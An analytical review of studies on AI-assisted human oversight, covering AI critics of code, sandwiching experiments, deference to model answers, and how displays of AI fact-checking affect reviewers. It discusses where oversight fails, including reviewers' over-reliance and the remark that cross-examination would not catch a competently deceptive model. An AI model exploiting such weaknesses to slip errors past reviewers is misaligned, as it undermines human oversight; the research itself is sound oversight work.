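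Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, and much less often about whether a critique mentioned the known bug. Random disagreement pulls preference rates towards 50%, so the critiques may differ more in quality than those rates suggest.

The models' lead over people was also smaller on natural bugs than on planted bugs, where raters preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The smaller lead is consistent with the natural bugs in this set being easier for people. The study's most impressive figures therefore come from the planted bugs, which are less natural.

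### The answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large sample of ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Where the model flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

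It is tempting to conclude that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a problem, but the two percentages describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had raised a problem, while the 6% comes from re-rating flawless answers without that selection. If the critic raised a problem in a share $c$ of all the flawless answers, the share of all answers that contractors downgraded with its help is

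$$0.24 \times c.$$

If $c$ is 25%, this comes to 6%, the same as re-rating without critiques. If $c$ is 50%, it is 12%. The comparison leaves $c$ out, so we cannot tell from it how many more problems the method finds per thousand answers.

Even a large yield would not prove that reading the critiques helped. Suppose the critic objects to a quarter of the answers, and these include all the bad ones that a second rater would find alone. An unassisted rater would then downgrade 24% of the selected answers too. The critic would have picked the right answers to check again, but its comments would have added nothing to the reviewer's judgement. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to have people re-rate the selected answers without seeing the critiques.

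Choosing which answers to check again is still useful because developers can't re-rate everything. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers with high-scoring critiques turned up more real problems and fewer false alarms. Most of the tasks were unlike those the critic was trained on.

### A test in which critiques didn't help

For most of the study, McAleese and colleagues assume that a reviewer who finds more problems will give better ratings. In an appendix, they report that they tried to measure the ratings directly and got broadly negative results.

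The researchers took difficult competition-style programming problems and asked ChatGPT for many solutions to each. Automatic tests determined which solutions worked. Contractors then saw one working and one failing solution, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the working one without running the code. The critiques produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

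McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the model that wrote the solutions. They had to sample many solutions to find a correct one, but sampled only one critique per solution, and the critic often couldn't find the bug. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, so a stronger one might do better. The researchers expect this kind of test to become more informative as models improve.

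This result resembles that of the comparison task OpenAI abandoned in the summary study. In both projects, critiques clearly changed what reviewers wrote but had no clear effect when reviewers had to pick the better of two answers. The comparison tests were small or used weak critics, so they don't rule out a benefit.

The best test would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the code they write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They warn that critic models may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that a consistent bias in the ratings could make the trained model worse.

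The study's other main limitation is that the code snippets were usually short, and reviewers never had to follow a program across several files. The study also did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, which a comment on one passage may not be enough to explain.

### Professional developers with and without AI comments

A controlled experiment from later in 2024 measured bugs found, time spent and confidence in a more ordinary code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, to review small Java or Python programs such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Most were maintenance problems, such as duplicated lines or documentation that didn't match the program, and a minority were functional bugs.

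Each developer was supposed to review three programs, each under a different condition: one unassisted, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that the researchers had written to include every planted issue. The researchers told developers that an AI had produced this last review. Developers could keep, change or delete the supplied comments. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition, balanced across the programs.

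| | Unassisted | Assisted by GPT-4 | Given the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Added by the reviewer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Mean time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Median time in minutes | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

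(The numbers added by the reviewer come from subtracting the kept issues from the total.)

Assisted developers reported about four more issues per review but found no more of the planted ones. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few of these themselves. They also searched less, adding 4.7 issues per review, compared with the 7.7 that unassisted developers reported. Assisted participants in the summary study also searched less, but they still found more planted flaws than unassisted participants. In the code experiment, the reduced searching seems to have cancelled out GPT-4's contribution.

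Across all 24 reviews, assisted developers also commented on fewer different lines of code than unassisted developers did (371 compared with 484). People who start from the same AI review tend to comment on the same places, so a second assisted reviewer may add less than a second unassisted one.

The experiment was too small to show that assistance had no effect. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the GPT-4 review multiplied the odds of finding a planted issue by 1.00, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 1.98. For a developer who finds half of the issues unassisted, that interval corresponds to finding 33% to 66% with assistance. The data are therefore compatible with a gain almost as large as the 18 points in the summary study. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the model treats issues found in the same review as independent.

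The extra issues that assisted developers reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional ones unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and those GPT-4 suggested averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments praised a method's logic and suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear. But GPT-4 missed a planted bug that converted numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

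The researchers had no proper count of false alarms. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised in an assisted review (81% if all the reviews are pooled), which the researchers took to mean that the developers thought them valid. But a developer can keep an incorrect comment, and the outside developers rated severity, not correctness. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase in reported issues was an improvement.

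The assisted reviews took longer on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements as errors. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

### Why the two studies disagree

CriticGPT made contractors' reviews more comprehensive, while GPT-4 did not help developers find more of the planted issues. One likely reason is that CriticGPT was a better critic. OpenAI trained it specifically to find bugs and gave it a search procedure, whereas Tufano and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single plain request for a detailed code review, and it missed more than half of the planted issues.

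The studies also used different measures. McAleese and colleagues asked raters whether a review had missed anything clear and severe, while Tufano and colleagues counted specific issues, many of which a rater might not have considered severe. The unassisted reviewers may also have been stronger in the Tufano study, where every participant had professional experience and the programs required no special knowledge. The contractors in the McAleese study wrote short reviews and didn't always know the libraries involved, so CriticGPT had more room to help them.

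The complete review gives some idea of how a much better critic would affect developers. Those who received it usually reported every planted issue, compared with half for those who worked alone, so they did accept correct comments about serious problems. But they were no faster and not significantly more confident. This condition probably overstates the benefit of a future critic, because the supplied review contained only real issues. Developers who trusted it completely would have done as well as those who checked every comment.

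Comments from people can also redirect a reviewer's attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped reviewers find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Comments can lead reviewers towards other bugs or away from them, depending on what the comments are about.

### AI code review since 2025

Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, and AI reviewers have changed considerably since then. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's later reviewer, which can read a whole code repository and run programs. They write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment.

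Human evaluators compared several versions of the new reviewer on recent changes to open-source programs. GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved it further. These results are for the AI alone, but they matter for assisted reviewers too, because each false alarm takes up a person's time.

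Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to make its comments more reliable. They want it to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If $P$ is the probability that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $A$ the additional damage from a false alarm, the comment is worthwhile when

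$$PS - V - (1-P)A > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > \frac{V+A}{S+A}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching a real bug saves an hour, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. A critic that is useful for serious bugs can therefore waste more time than it saves when it also reports trivial ones.

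The 2024 study had a different aim, which was mainly to make reviews more comprehensive. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an oversensitive automatic checker is acceptable during training because its main job is to catch errors, but a developer who sees too many false alarms will stop using the tool.

Workplace studies from 2025 mostly asked developers what they thought of such tools. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the car-software company WirelessCar, one that supplied a review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to start from the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues' results suggest some caution about this preference, since starting from a supplied review narrowed developers' attention in their study.

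*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that nine expert developers at the telecoms company used an AI reviewer in their daily work for fifteen days, and four said it saved them time. The researchers also planted bugs in 15 short and medium-sized pieces of code, and the AI found bugs in all of them, but these were relatively easy. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) uses planted faults and a control group, but it tests the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code, not whether AI comments help people review it.

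Companies that run these tools on a large scale publish usage figures, which are easy to misread as measures of accuracy. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its AI reviewer gives actionable feedback in 71% of reviews and leaves no comments in the other 29%. This counts every review with a comment as actionable, so the 71% doesn't measure the share of comments that are correct.

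OpenAI's figure is somewhat more informative. Developers there change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. A change suggests that the developer found the comment useful, but it doesn't prove there was a bug, and developers may ignore a correct comment about something unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer cases of code needing a bug fix after it was merged into the main program. That would be better evidence that the tool improves error detection, but they give no numbers and no comparison with developers who reviewed similar code without it.

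## The case that assisted people mainly inherit the model's accuracy

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as comprehensive as its own, so perhaps assisted people mostly pass on the model's judgement. Question-answering experiments can test this more directly than code reviews, because each question has a known answer and researchers can easily score the model alone.

The sceptical argument began as a reply to an encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). People who answered hard questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes did better than either people or the chatbot did alone.

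### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Non-experts work with a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, who judge only the final result. If non-experts can get reliable answers from the model without expert help, the same method might work on problems where no expert exists. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using an answer key in place of experts. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it.

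The study used two existing sets of four-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams for high-school, undergraduate and professional students. One question asked for the legal name of a clause that limits land to two-acre plots for single-family houses. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on texts of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole text.

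The data-labelling company Surge AI hired ten participants, five for each question set. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. This order put the model at a slight disadvantage, because people had more practice by the time they worked alone. Participants could not search the web, but they saw the correct answer after each question. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot trained with human feedback, and participants could reset the conversation at any time.

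The published results cover only four of the five people in each question set's group. The researchers excluded one person from each group who, without help, did far better than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. They did this because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. They suspected that one had an unusual talent for trivia and the other for speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. Including these two would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to notice when assistance doesn't help.

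| Questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted individuals | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unassisted group vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted individuals | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The group votes give more weight to confident answers. The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model picked the most promising version.

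Assisted individuals beat the best method by about 10 points on both question sets, so the result meets the strict standard of complementarity. With 100 questions and four people, the standard error of each assisted average is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how similar the four people's mistakes were, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### How the researchers explained the gain

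Bowman and colleagues concluded that current models could help people with difficult tasks, and that researchers could already use them to study scalable oversight. They did not think simply chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable systems.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" partly credits the participants' tactics for their results. On MMLU, participants asked the model for definitions and facts before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them too early. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story.

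These tactics didn't always work. One question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked about two of the styles in separate conversations, and both times the model rejected the style it was asked about and favoured democratic or "participative" leadership. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Cross-examination works by exposing contradictions, but here the model made much the same mistake both times.

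Access to the model also made people more confident. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The group vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right, which leaves about 16 wrong.

### Shorter conversations, better answers

Recchia and colleagues doubted that the tactics explained the gain. They obtained the transcripts of the original conversations and of a replication Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. On MMLU, people who questioned the model more did worse, although one might expect the opposite if questioning exposed its errors.

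| Average messages sent by the participant | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 |

In the original MMLU data, accuracy was highest when participants sent the model no messages. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and 15% lower odds in the replication. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to answer correctly. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference.

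Recchia and colleagues suggest that many MMLU participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. They would then need only a short conversation with the model when they deferred, and none when they knew the answer.

The pattern fits this rule, but it doesn't show that long conversations were useless, because people presumably talk longer about harder questions. If a conversation raised someone's chance of being right from 40% to 60%, their accuracy would still be lower than on an easy question that needed no conversation. The statistical tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. The reanalysis does show that people can outperform the model without being good at finding its mistakes.

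### The answer-or-defer rule

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. A person knows 20 of the answers for certain, and which ones they know is unrelated to which ones the model gets right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person knows the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Person does not know | 60 | 20 |

If a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and copies the other 80 from a model that is right 75% of the time, the model gets 60 of those 80 right. The pair then scores 80%, five points more than the model alone. The person gets this score without detecting a flaw in any argument, and possibly without reading one.

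In general, if the person knows a share $K$ of the answers and the model is right with probability $m$, the pair's accuracy is

$$K + (1-K)\,m = m + K(1-m).$$

The gain over the model is therefore $K(1-m)$. It comes only from questions whose answers the person knows and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as the model improves. With $K$ at 20%, the gain is 5 percentage points for a model that is right 75% of the time, 2 at 90% and 0.4 at 98%. This is why Recchia and colleagues think the rule would fail as a way to supervise very capable systems.

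The example favors the pair in two ways. Questions that are easy for people tend to be easy for models too, and if the model gets 19 of the person's 20 known questions right, the gain falls to one point. The example also assumes that the person is right whenever they feel certain. If they feel certain of 20 answers but only 14 are right, the pair scores 74%, which is worse than copying the model every time.

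Following the rule also makes people worse at catching the model's errors. Suppose each question has two options, so an unassisted person guesses right on half of the 80 questions they don't know and scores 60% overall. Of the 25 questions the model gets wrong, this person gets 15 right (5 from knowledge and 10 by guessing). With the model's help, they get only the 5 they know. Complementarity and over-reliance can therefore occur together, with overall accuracy rising from 60% to 80% while accuracy on the model's mistakes falls from 60% to 20%.

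### How much of the original gain the rule explains

A rough calculation shows that the rule could account for the whole MMLU result. Suppose the unassisted participants knew a share $K$ of the answers and guessed the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Their score of 57.2% then implies

$$K + \frac{1-K}{4} = 0.572, \qquad K \approx 0.43.$$

If they had answered those 43% themselves and copied the model on the rest, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%.

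The close match is partly luck. People have hunches as well as certainties, and the calculation assumes the model did no better on the questions people knew. If the model got 70% of those right, its accuracy on the remaining questions would be lower, and the rule would give a score of only about 70%. About 5 points would then need another explanation, such as skilful questioning.

The rule fits QuALITY less well, because people could hardly know the answers to questions about a story they hadn't read. They still learned something in five minutes without the model, scoring 48.6% when guessing would have given 25%. Even if assisted participants had learned just as much on their own and otherwise copied the model's direct answers, they would have scored 72%, below the measured 76.8%. Copying answers as good as those from the model's best method would raise the figure to about 77%, so deference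 could still explain the result. But assisted participants had less time to search for themselves while also talking to the model.

The participants' habit of looking up quotations is a more convincing explanation. The model searched a text they had no time to read, and they could check its evidence in seconds. This is closer to how critiques are supposed to help than anything in the MMLU results.

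### A test with questions that people could not answer

Recchia and colleagues tested whether the gain would hold when people knew very little, using 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The researchers had asked it every question beforehand and arranged the sets so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

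Participants first gave a probability for each answer on their own. They then talked to the model and could revise their probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. They could not use the web. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, in the hope that considering the opposite view would reduce confirmation bias.

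| | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before talking to the model | 55% | 51–58% |
| Afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% | 65–73% |
| Afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% | 69–77% |
| Model alone | 75% | fixed by design |

Assistance raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71% across both groups, but they still did significantly worse than the model alone, so this was augmentation without complementarity. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Assisted people also scored lower than they would have by following the answer-or-defer rule perfectly. Their unassisted score of 55% on two-option questions suggests that they knew about 10% of the answers, in which case the rule would have given them 77.5%.

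Participants lost more by departing from the model's right answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones. The model's initial answer was wrong for 192 of the 768 questions they faced, and they got 72 of those (38%) right. That is worse than chance, although the scoring was a little harsh because it counted a probability of exactly 50% as wrong. When the model was right, participants were right about 82% of the time, so they made about 100 mistakes that they could have avoided by copying it.

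Some of the 72 successes did involve real scrutiny. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 40 of them, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had simply switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In most of the remaining 12, the participant had made a slip or had learned nothing useful from the conversation. So people overcame a wrong answer through their own questioning about a fifth of the time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

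### Arguments for both answers

Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy overall. However, the group that read both arguments was more accurate than the other group on questions the model had got wrong. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

The arguments also made people more cautious about the model. Participants who read them typically tripled their odds on its initial answer, while the others multiplied theirs by about five. The researchers found no loss of accuracy from this caution when the model was right. It did make the final probabilities less accurate on average, because the model was right three times out of four and trusting it more usually helped.

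Half the participants in each group also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5, after reading one of their conversations, could imitate their strategy and improve its own accuracy on new questions by at least 10 points. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect, and nobody earned it. One participant, whose conversations were especially long, came close by raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think this strategy mostly gave the model more room to reconsider its answer and was not a particularly clever way to check its claims.

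### Twenty minutes of online checking

People recruited for a single session may not try very hard, and without the web they had nothing to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues addressed both problems in their main experiment. They hired 106 British freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. All of the freelancers had done a small version of the task before. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and was paid $17.50 per question.

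For each question, participants gave initial probabilities and then read an answer with reasoning by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They revised their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and then gave final probabilities. About half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs it had interpreted as "cry" and "scream".

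The guidance did not help. People who received it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people who didn't answered 74% correctly. The difference has a standard error of about one point, so a benefit of more than a point is unlikely. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did significantly worse (72% against 74%). That gap disappeared in the second wave of 39 participants, who got a $15 bonus for each correct answer and slightly different instructions.

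The research questions were not very good. Recchia and colleagues had experts judge the questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong. The experts thought that 39% of them would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 marked as high priority. People who followed the other questions may have wasted their limited time. So the experiment is a fair test of the guidance GPT-4 could give, but it is weaker evidence of what good guidance could achieve.

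Both groups scored almost exactly what they would have scored by always copying the model. A separate group of ten people used only the web and averaged 73%. This group was too small for a precise comparison (its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%), and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, if the mistakes of web searchers and GPT-4 were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 93% of the questions. People who had both sources scored 74%, so they apparently did little to combine them. Two of the ten web-only participants scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers.

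### Growing confidence in wrong answers

On average, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. The research still had some value, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. They often looked for something that contradicted the AI and grew more confident when they found nothing. One person who could not settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

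This reasoning isn't foolish in itself. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes 40% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should become more confident, because the chance that the answer is right is now

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 83\%.$$

But when the answer is wrong, the search exposes it 40% of the time, and confidence then drops to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%. Any search should lower average confidence in wrong answers if people weigh its results correctly. The rise that Recchia and colleagues measured suggests that people gave too much weight to supporting evidence, or too little to the possibility that their search had missed something.

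Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is plausible. However, only twelve questions had a wrong AI answer, and the web may have been misleading on some of them. GPT-4 learned from much of the same material, so a source that contributed to the model's error could also mislead a person who had never seen its answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether a larger group who searched without seeing the AI's answer moved towards the same mistakes.

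### What changes with newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2022 or 2023, and AI has since improved relative to people on QuALITY. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI is so much better than people on this question set that combining their answers with its own makes little difference. The formula for the answer-or-defer rule predicts this when a model leaves few errors for people to correct. The same study found that AI suggestions helped people when the suggestions made checking easier, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. Bowman's participants used quotations similarly.

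In other tasks, people still get some items right that models get wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of people judged 62.5% of the AI-safety items correctly, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Overruling Sonnet on only those items could therefore have raised accuracy to 78%, but people would have had to recognise which of their answers were better than the model's. In practice, assistance raised or lowered people's accuracy by only a few points.

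### What the criticism leaves standing

Inherited accuracy can still be useful. Going from 55% to 71% is a large improvement for someone who has to make the decision and would otherwise be almost guessing. It is a problem when the person's job is to supervise the model, because a rater who copies the model's answers will also approve its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little" about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. They tested two simple forms of help on two-option questions in specialised fields and did not test longer debates between models. They also expect confirmation bias may be weaker when the work is easier to evaluate or when the reviewers are experts.

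This criticism applies less directly to the experiments with critiques. A participant given an answer to a legal question can adopt it without understanding the law, whereas a reviewer given a critique has a specific claim to check against the program or the text.

But reviewers can also defer to critiques, which may explain part of the gain in the summary study. Deference can't explain everything in the code study, where the contractors must have used their own judgement to filter out some of CriticGPT's false alarms.

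## The case that the gain depends on what reviewers are shown, and when

An AI that checks facts produces search results, quotations and an argument as well as a verdict. Reviewers could see any of the first three without the verdict, which would prevent them from copying it. Jain and colleagues tested which of these help reviewers. They also asked which cases should go to a person, because their AI was more accurate than people overall but less accurate where it was unsure.

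### Sources or explanations

A smaller experiment had already suggested that the display matters. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each group saw different material. The AI was ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly.

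| What reviewers saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs from Wikipedia | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | – | 73% | 56% |

Source paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanations raised overall accuracy about equally, but people who read an explanation did much worse than the unassisted group when ChatGPT was wrong. They also spent less time on each claim, one minute compared with two and a half for people who read the paragraphs. People who received both took as long as those who read only the paragraphs, yet got only 43% right when ChatGPT was wrong. The groups were small, but the results suggest that showing reviewers sources without ChatGPT's verdict protects them better than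 showing them both.

Bridgers (2024) warned of the same over-reliance in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before her Google DeepMind team had results to share. The team was therefore exploring different ways to present the AI's work, some of them less likely to lead reviewers towards the AI's conclusion.

### The sentences and the AI that checked them

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when it was still called Bard. In the researchers' made-up example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the reviewer must judge a sentence saying that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Reviewers saw the whole answer and could search the web. They were crowdworkers from Prolific, chosen for general competence rather than skill in checking facts.

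The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained on human demonstrations. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of its correctly formatted runs that agreed with the majority verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, well above the 75.1% for individual reviewers and the 80.6% for their majority vote.

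### Sending the uncertain cases to people

A panel that is 7 points less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result if it judges only the cases where the AI has low confidence. For hybridization, Jain and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 62% and left the 280 sentences at or below it to people. On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unassisted majority vote 71.3%.

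On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 1,513 times, or 92%. If the panel is right on a share $h$ of the 280, then

$$\text{total accuracy} = \frac{1513 + 280\,h}{1918}.$$

With the panel's accuracy $h$ at 71.3%, total accuracy is 89.3%, which is 1.6 points better than the AI alone. The gain is small because the panel judges only 15% of the sentences, so an extra point of panel accuracy adds about 0.15 points to the total. Even a perfect panel would raise the total only to 93.5%. More than half of the AI's mistakes (roughly 125 of about 236) were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so the panel would never see them.

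The method also needs a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong. This AI's score tracked its accuracy fairly well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and hybridization added only 0.4 points.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they then measured the result, which, as they acknowledge, probably makes 89.3% slightly too high. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement did not depend on the exact threshold they chose.

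### Ten ways of presenting the same research

In the second wave, the researchers divided reviewers into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. The results below are for individual reviewers on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What reviewers saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
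| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Overall verdict only | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
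| Two opposed reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The remaining two groups saw the AI's reasoning or confidence without a verdict. They did better than unassisted reviewers when the AI was right and not clearly worse when it was wrong, but their overall gain was not significant either.

One chart's caption gives the unassisted score on these sentences as 69.3%, but the statistical results give it as 67.3%. Only 67.3% is consistent with the separate scores of 71.3% and 61.5%, so the gain from evidence was probably 6 points rather than 4.

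Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The gain cannot come from copying the AI's verdicts, because reviewers in this group did not see them, and anyone who copied them all would have scored 60.5%, worse than working alone. The result is evidence against the view that assisted people's accuracy mainly reflects the model's, at least for this kind of help. Reviewers still depended on the AI's choice of quotations.

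That selection may have made the difference. People who saw only the search results scored about the same as people who worked alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that this group may have ignored the results, but the group spent longer on each sentence than any other, which fits badly with that explanation. They may have read a lot of text without finding the relevant lines. But the difference in scores between search results with and without selected quotations was not itself significant.

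Reviewers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much, despite several warnings. The display was labelled experimental, with a warning to be careful because it could be misleading. The instructions also said that the AI made mistakes and that reviewers should use its information only as far as they thought it valid.

### Why the best display depends on the cases

The figures for the full report, meaning evidence, reasoning and verdicts together, show how a large benefit and a large loss can nearly cancel out. When the AI was right, the report raised accuracy by about 15 points. When the AI was wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 16. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, the overall change was

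$$0.605 \times 14.7 - 0.395 \times 16.5 \approx +2.4 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for evidence alone gives a gain of nearly 6 points, because accuracy rose by 8 points when the AI was right and by 2.5 when it was wrong.

If these effects stayed the same on other sentences, the full report would be better than evidence alone wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On the whole set of 1,918 sentences, the full report would add about 11 points, compared with 7 for evidence alone. Someone who tested both displays on a typical sample could therefore choose the full report, even though evidence alone would be better for the uncertain cases that hybridization sends to people.

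The effects probably do vary with difficulty, so the 74% is only illustrative. However, Jain and colleagues also found that some other displays did better than evidence when the AI was more confident. This had little practical use, because the AI alone did better still on those sentences. When they varied the display with the AI's confidence, they got no further improvement.

### What happened with two opposed reports

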